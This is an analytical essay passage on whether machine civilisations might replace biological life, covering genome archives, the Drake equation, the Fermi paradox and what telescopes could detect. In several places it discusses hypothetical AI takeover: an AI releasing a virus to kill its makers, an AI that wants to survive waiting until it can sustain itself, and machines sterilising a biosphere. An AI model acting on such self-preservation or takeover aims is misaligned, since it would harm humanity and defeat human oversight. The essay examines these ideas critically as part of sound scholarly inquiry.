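Machines might decide that keeping organisms alive was too much trouble and store their genomes instead. If every organism then died, the machines could claim that nothing was lost for good, because they could rebuild life whenever they wanted. Harry briefly mentions a similar idea for interstellar travel, in which a ship carries colonists and their biosphere as genetic code and grows them on arrival.

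The first difficulty is that a genome can't start a cell by itself. A cell needs working ribosomes and enzymes before it can use its DNA. Mautner notes that even the simplest cell contains thousands of complex molecules working together inside a membrane. When scientists re-created a bacterium from a stored sequence in 2010, they put the synthetic genome into a living cell of a related species. After the last cell had died, no such host would exist. The machines would have to build one from non-living parts, the same kind of problem researchers would face in making the first mirror bacterium. Nothing suggests this is impossible, and the archive could include detailed maps of working cells. But until somebody had done it, the claim that the loss was reversible would be a guess.

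Animals and plants would need more than a first cell. A mammal embryo develops in a womb, and a calf gets many of its gut microbes from its mother. Young whales and songbirds learn calls from older ones. If the archive held one genome per species, every rebuilt population would start with nearly identical individuals, and a single disease might kill them all. The archive would also lack every species that nobody had sequenced, including the many that biologists have never described.

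Rebuilding a forest would take soil, fungi, insects and trees of different ages, and many of these can't survive until some of the others are there. Machines with enough time could introduce them in stages, starting with microbes and simple plants. This would probably produce a working forest, but it would not be the same forest that had died.

Even a perfect copy would have a different origin. Every cell alive today came from an earlier cell, in a chain that goes back about four billion years. A rebuilt organism would inherit the information in that chain, but no cell would connect it to its ancestors. Jebari and Sandberg describe the philosopher Robert Elliot's argument that the value of natural things depends partly on how they came about. In his view, a rebuilt forest lacks something that the original had, just as a perfect forgery of a painting does. Eric Katz goes further and argues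 that restored nature has no natural value at all, only usefulness. These arguments count against the archive, but Jebari and Sandberg reply that they don't count against a sunshade, which would protect an existing biosphere as a levee protects a freshwater lake from the sea.

Elliot's argument seems weaker over long periods. If a rebuilt forest evolved by itself for ten million years, it would have a long natural history, and it is hard to see why its artificial start should still matter so much. Mautner's biotic ethics could count the rebuilding as a full recovery, since genes and proteins would be reproducing each other again. For someone who cares about experience, new whales could live as well as the old ones did, but the old ones would still be dead, and any good lives that animals might have had while the archive sat unused would still be lost.

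A seed bank avoids much of this problem. Seeds contain working cells, so a planet with viable seeds still has nucleic-acid life on it, even if nothing is growing. Botanists in Israel have grown a date palm from a seed about 2,000 years old. But seeds eventually die, so somebody has to plant them and harvest new ones. To preserve future choices, machines could therefore store the genomes and also tend some living soil, a pond and a few forests. These would maintain working cells and unbroken lines of descent, and would require very few resources compared with an artificial sun.

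## Postbiological civilisations on other planets

Machines may already have replaced their makers on planets much older than the Earth. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, notes that rocky planets in our galaxy are about 7 billion years old on average. If technology usually takes as long to appear as it did here, a typical civilisation would be about 2.5 billion years ahead of ours. Yet astronomers have found no sign of technology beyond the Earth, from either organisms or machines. They call this puzzle the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. Nobody has observed a postbiological transition, so astrobiologists have to argue from what has happened on Earth and from what their searches have failed to find.

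### Counting civilisations

Astronomers involved in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, N, with the Drake equation:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R* is the number of suitable stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of them with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. Life appears on a fraction fl of the habitable planets, intelligence evolves on a fraction fi of those with life, and detectable technology appears on a fraction fc of the planets with intelligence. L is the number of years that technology stays detectable. The first three terms are fairly well known, but the last four are mostly guesswork.

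Crawford assumes that the first six terms of the Drake equation are as favourable as possible and multiply to one new civilisation per year, so the number of civilisations existing now (N) equals their average lifetime in years (L). If civilisations last 1,000 years, about 1,000 would exist now, or one for every 100 million stars, and searches could easily have missed them. But some 10 billion would have existed over the galaxy's history, and any of them could have sent something to the Solar System.

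The equation doesn't require civilisations to be biological. *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2018 a committee on SETI terminology defined intelligence as the capacity to build technology that astronomers could detect. A machine civilisation would qualify even if its planet had no organisms left.

### Dick's argument

Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, argues that we may live in a "postbiological universe", in which most intelligence is artificial. He starts from three premises:

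1. Other civilisations could be billions of years old. The first Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence then took 5 billion years to evolve, as it roughly did on Earth, the first civilisations appeared some 7.5 billion years ago.
2. Technological civilisations can last much longer than a century. Humanity, the only known example, has had radio for about 100 years. An impact big enough to bring down civilisation happens perhaps every 300,000 years, and a civilisation that had settled in space could survive one.
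3. Over long periods, cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution and produces something beyond biological intelligence.

The third premise depends on Dick's Intelligence Principle. He thinks the main force driving cultural evolution is the preservation and improvement of knowledge and intelligence, and concludes that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". A society that chose not to improve its intelligence would risk losing out to competitors that improved theirs. Because brains limit what genetic engineering can achieve, he expects the improvement to come mainly from AI. Mixtures of organism and machine might dominate between 100 and 1,000 years after a civilisation enters the computer age, and after 1,000 years the change to postbiological intelligence would almost certainly be complete.

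Dick concludes that only one civilisation in a million is biological, because the biological stage lasts about a thousand years and the machine stage about a billion. His reasoning can be written as

biological share = B / (B + qM)

where B is the length of the biological stage, M is the length of the machine stage and q is the fraction of civilisations that make the transition. Dick's figure assumes that they all do. If only 1 per cent did and the rest died out after a thousand years, the biological share would still be just one in 10,000. But if every civilisation made the transition and the machines lasted only 10,000 years, one in 11 would be biological. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on machines lasting an extremely long time.

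The cosmologist Martin Rees makes a similar argument from timing. In Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015), he expects machines to overtake humans within perhaps one or two centuries and then keep evolving for billions of years. If other civilisations follow the same course, astronomers are very unlikely to catch one in the "brief sliver of time" when it is still organic. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio call human-level organic intelligence "just a brief phase".

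### Where the inference could fail

Dick admits there is no accepted theory of cultural evolution, even for Earth. He extrapolates only from trends on Earth, which has not itself become postbiological. He also assumes that machines can match or exceed human intelligence, and that civilisations far older than ours have had time to build them.

The Intelligence Principle may not hold everywhere. Dick accepts that forecasters may underestimate moral resistance to replacing a species, but he expects it to weaken over time. This is plausible where states or companies compete. But a civilisation with a single stable government would have no rival to overtake it, and might decide that its members were intelligent enough.

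Even if the principle is right, it predicts intelligent machines but not whether their makers disappear. People could improve the intelligence available to them by building machines that worked for them, and go on living alongside them. Rees allows for this when he writes that an alien machine's organic ancestors might still live on their home planet or have died out long ago. In the first case, most of the thinking in the universe could be artificial without any biosphere having ended.

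The long machine stage is also an assumption. To have a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, a civilisation confined to one place would have to keep its yearly risk of fatal failure as tiny as the caretakers of a sunshade would. Spreading out would make survival much easier, but it would also make the civilisation easier to notice.

### Machines that stay at home

Several astronomers think the postbiological transition could explain why searches have found nothing. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, assume that advanced civilisations care a great deal about processing information efficiently. Physics sets a minimum energy for each bit that a conventional computer processes:

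E = kT ln 2

Here k is a physical constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. An ideal computer at 30 kelvins could do ten times as much computation with the same energy as one at 300 kelvins, which is slightly above room temperature. Starlight keeps matter warmer in the inner galaxy, so Ćirković and Bradbury expect such civilisations to migrate towards the galaxy's cold outer regions until raw materials become too scarce. They suggest looking for them there.

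The proposal depends on civilisations having computers close to the ideal limit. Until they do, better engineering at home would save more energy than moving somewhere colder.

Ćirković and Bradbury also suggest that postbiological evolution might be a seventh "megatrajectory" in the history of life. The palaeontologists Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach had described six of these large-scale changes, each of which opened up new ways to live: the origin of life, the diversification of bacteria and other simple cells, the diversification of more complex single cells, many-celled bodies, the move onto land, and intelligence and technology. The main change in the seventh would be in how evolution works, since machines could design improvements and pass them on directly instead of waiting for natural selection. Ćirković and Bradbury add that this stage could abandon living material wholly, partly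 or not at all. Like the plateau, collapse and transition scheme, their description leaves the fate of the biosphere open.

*Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) argues that machines would have little reason to spread. It contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps colonising new stars, with a "city-state", which stays compact and makes better use of what it has. Organisms tend to spread because natural selection favoured ancestors that filled new habitats and left many offspring. Uploaded minds would have no genes to pass on, no infants to protect and many ways to copy themselves. Ćirković finds it inconsistent that many futurists explain human ambitions by natural selection and then expect beings without that biology to share them.

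A city-state also wouldn't need to move when its star ran out of fuel. Fusion turns less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into usable energy, and Ćirković estimates that the gravity of the star's remains could supply at least ten times as much. Long delays in communication would make a large empire inefficient. He still expects a city-state to send out small probes to find out what was happening elsewhere.

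Rees and Livio agree that machine civilisations need not be expansionist and might live "quiet, contemplative lives" for a billion years. They assume that natural selection would no longer shape such civilisations. That might be true of a single coordinated system, but Hendrycks's argument about selection would still apply to rival machines. Ćirković gives good reasons not to assume that machines would expand, but he doesn't show that they wouldn't.

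### AI as a Great Filter

A bleaker explanation is that AI destroys civilisations before they can spread. Robin Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops lifeless matter from developing into civilisations that last and expand. Garrett (2024) proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI could be this filter. He argues that AI improves much faster than space travel because it depends mainly on data and computing power, while settlers have to cope with radiation, huge energy needs and untested ways of living. Almost every civilisation would therefore face superintelligent AI while still on one planet, with no distant settlement to survive a disaster.

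Garrett estimates that civilisations would last 100 to 200 years after they became detectable. He puts the product of the first three terms of the Drake equation at about 0.1 and, optimistically, the product of the next three at 0.1 as well. The equation then becomes N = 0.01 × L, where L is the detectable lifetime in years, which gives only one or two civilisations in the galaxy at any time. Searches would almost certainly have missed them.

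*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes two conditions that Bostrom set for a technological filter. Nearly all advanced civilisations must discover the technology, and it must destroy nearly all of those that do. The paper's own example, biotechnology, shows that the destruction needn't be quick. If half of all civilisations die every 700 years, only one in 10²⁴ is left after 56,000 years. This assumes that the risk stays that high throughout, but a civilisation could reduce it by settling other planets.

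Garrett's account of how AI would destroy civilisations creates a difficulty for Bostrom's second condition. In one of his scenarios, AI-controlled weapons start a nuclear war that destroys organisms and machines alike. In another, a superintelligent AI releases a virus that kills its makers. That AI survives and could remain detectable, and Garrett himself says that such a civilisation would be especially well adapted to space travel.

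His conclusion therefore holds only if the machines die as well. This could happen if an AI killed its makers before it could sustain itself. An AI that wanted to survive would wait, as Cotra points out, but a weapon or a badly designed system might not. For this to explain the silence, nearly every civilisation in the galaxy would have to make the same mistake.

### Why replacement does not explain the silence

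Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that AI makes the Fermi paradox harder to solve. Once machines can mine, build and repair without help, a civilisation can send small probes instead of living settlers. Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1 per cent of the speed of light takes about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, as much energy as a square kilometre of space near the Earth receives from the Sun in about nine hours. At that speed a probe would cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

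Ivliev thinks at least some machine civilisations would want backups of their knowledge far from home, or a closer look at other living planets. One such civilisation would be enough. Crawford cites the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that all civilisations behave alike. He raises it against the idea that aliens have agreed to hide from us, but it is an equally strong objection to Ćirković's city-states. If 10 billion civilisations had arisen in the galaxy and only one in a million had expanded, there would have been 10,000 expansions.

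A machine takeover therefore can't explain the silence by itself. A full explanation also needs a reason why the machines almost never spread, why they die, or why astronomers can't see them.

Ivliev favours a different explanation, that no old and stable machine civilisation has arisen close enough to reach us. But he also expects such civilisations to expand quietly, using small, mostly dormant probes instead of giant structures. This weakens his case, because so few people have looked for such probes that not finding any is poor evidence that none exist. Ivliev cites a survey that found no galaxy whose civilisations had obviously turned most of its starlight into waste heat. The survey is evidence against the most conspicuous kind of expansion, but it used mid-infrared light, and Ćirković and Bradbury's cold computers would give off most of their heat at longer wavelengths.

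Crawford describes a search that might find even secretive civilisations. Any civilisation that works in space produces debris, and starlight can push micron-sized specks of it into interstellar space. Some could have settled in the soil of the Moon, which has been collecting dust for billions of years. If careful searches found no specks of manufactured alloy, that would suggest spacefaring civilisations of any kind have been rare. Crawford thinks they probably have been, because one or more of the biological steps in the Drake equation seldom happens.

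### What the equation leaves out

Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, offers an explanation in which nobody has to die. He replaces L with the length of time for which a civilisation uses technology that we can detect:

τ = ln(Kmax/Kmin) / α

Kmin is the level at which a civilisation's technology becomes detectable, Kmax is the level at which it becomes too advanced for us to recognise, and α is the rate of progress. Garrett assumes a millionfold improvement between the two levels, which takes about 20 doublings. If technology doubles in power every 25 years, the civilisation is detectable for about 500 years. If AI shortens the doubling time to one year, it is detectable for about 20 years.

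The estimate assumes that civilisations stop producing anything we could detect. Garrett mentions that some might leave powerful radio beacons running for thousands of years, and that waste heat could remain visible. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) recommends searching for this heat. Better communication technology alone wouldn't hide a civilisation that used a great deal of energy.

Garrett's two papers show how little the Drake equation reveals about the fate of civilisations. The equation gives one or two detectable civilisations whether they die out after 100 to 200 years, as in the first paper, or only stop being detectable after that time and may still be flourishing, as in the second.

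The equation can also fail to reflect the end of a biosphere. Suppose a civilisation becomes detectable, builds machines after 500 years and lets them destroy every organism on its planet. If the machines keep transmitting for a billion years, L is a billion years. An astronomer counting signals would rank the civilisation among the galaxy's great successes, even though an ecocentrist would say its planet lost everything of value after the first 500 years. Rees and Livio, like Greaves, think it matters whether the machines are conscious. They would welcome a future run by conscious machines but find one run by unconscious machines rather bleak.

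Losing the biosphere might matter even to someone who cares only about the number of civilisations. Crawford points out that a planet like the Earth could in principle produce dozens of technological species, one after another, over a billion years or more. Machine succession would leave that possibility open if it spared the biosphere, but not if it sterilised the planet.

### What a telescope could see

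Stevens and colleagues worked out what traces a civilisation might leave if it destroyed itself. They left out natural disasters because their traces would not show that intelligent life had existed there. The table combines their estimates for self-destruction with what one would expect after a natural sterilisation or a succession.

| Event | Possible signs | How long they last |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sterilisation | Most methane disappears within decades, and oxygen much later | Permanent |
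| Nuclear war | A flash of gamma rays, glowing air, damaged ozone and dust | Up to about 5 years |
| Engineered epidemic that kills all animals | Extra methane and ethane from decaying bodies | Up to about 30 years |
| Grey goo | Fine dust that makes the planet look unusually bright when fully lit | Thousands of years |
| Succession that spares the biosphere | Gases from living things, with industrial gases or waste heat | As long as both remain |
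| Succession that ends the biosphere | Industrial gases or waste heat, but eventually no gases from living things | As long as the machines remain |

Most traces of self-destruction would be faint or brief. If every nuclear weapon on Earth exploded at once, the gamma-ray flash would look as bright as a nearby gamma-ray burst only to an observer closer than Saturn. Dust from a nuclear war could outlast the flash, but an asteroid impact might produce the same dust. Astronomers would need to see several signs in quick succession to be confident that a war had happened.

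Industrial pollution could last much longer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, stay in the air for 10 to 100,000 years, depending on the type. Short-lived CFCs would show that somebody was still making them. If only the long-lived ones remained, Stevens and colleagues suggest three explanations, all of which could produce the same spectrum: the civilisation had died, it had stopped polluting, or it had passed through a technological "Singularity" and become something fundamentally different, which they describe as transmutation rather than death.

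Other evidence might help to tell them apart. Large amounts of oxygen and methane together would suggest that the biosphere had survived, but not that the species that made the CFCs had. If a planet gave off several per cent more heat than it absorbed from its star, technology might be producing the extra heat, since the Earth's interior adds less than a tenth of 1 per cent. That test would work for machines that used nuclear power, but not for machines on the ground that ran on sunlight. Giant structures around a star would be easier to see. Crawford reports that they may fall apart fairly quickly without maintenance, so an intact one would suggest that its owners, or their machines, were still maintaining it.

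Machines that had moved into deep space would be much harder to identify. If they had destroyed their planet's biosphere before leaving, astronomers who studied only the planet might find a few long-lived CFCs in its atmosphere and conclude that its civilisation had killed itself. After about 100,000 years the CFCs would be gone, and the planet would look as though nothing intelligent had ever lived there.
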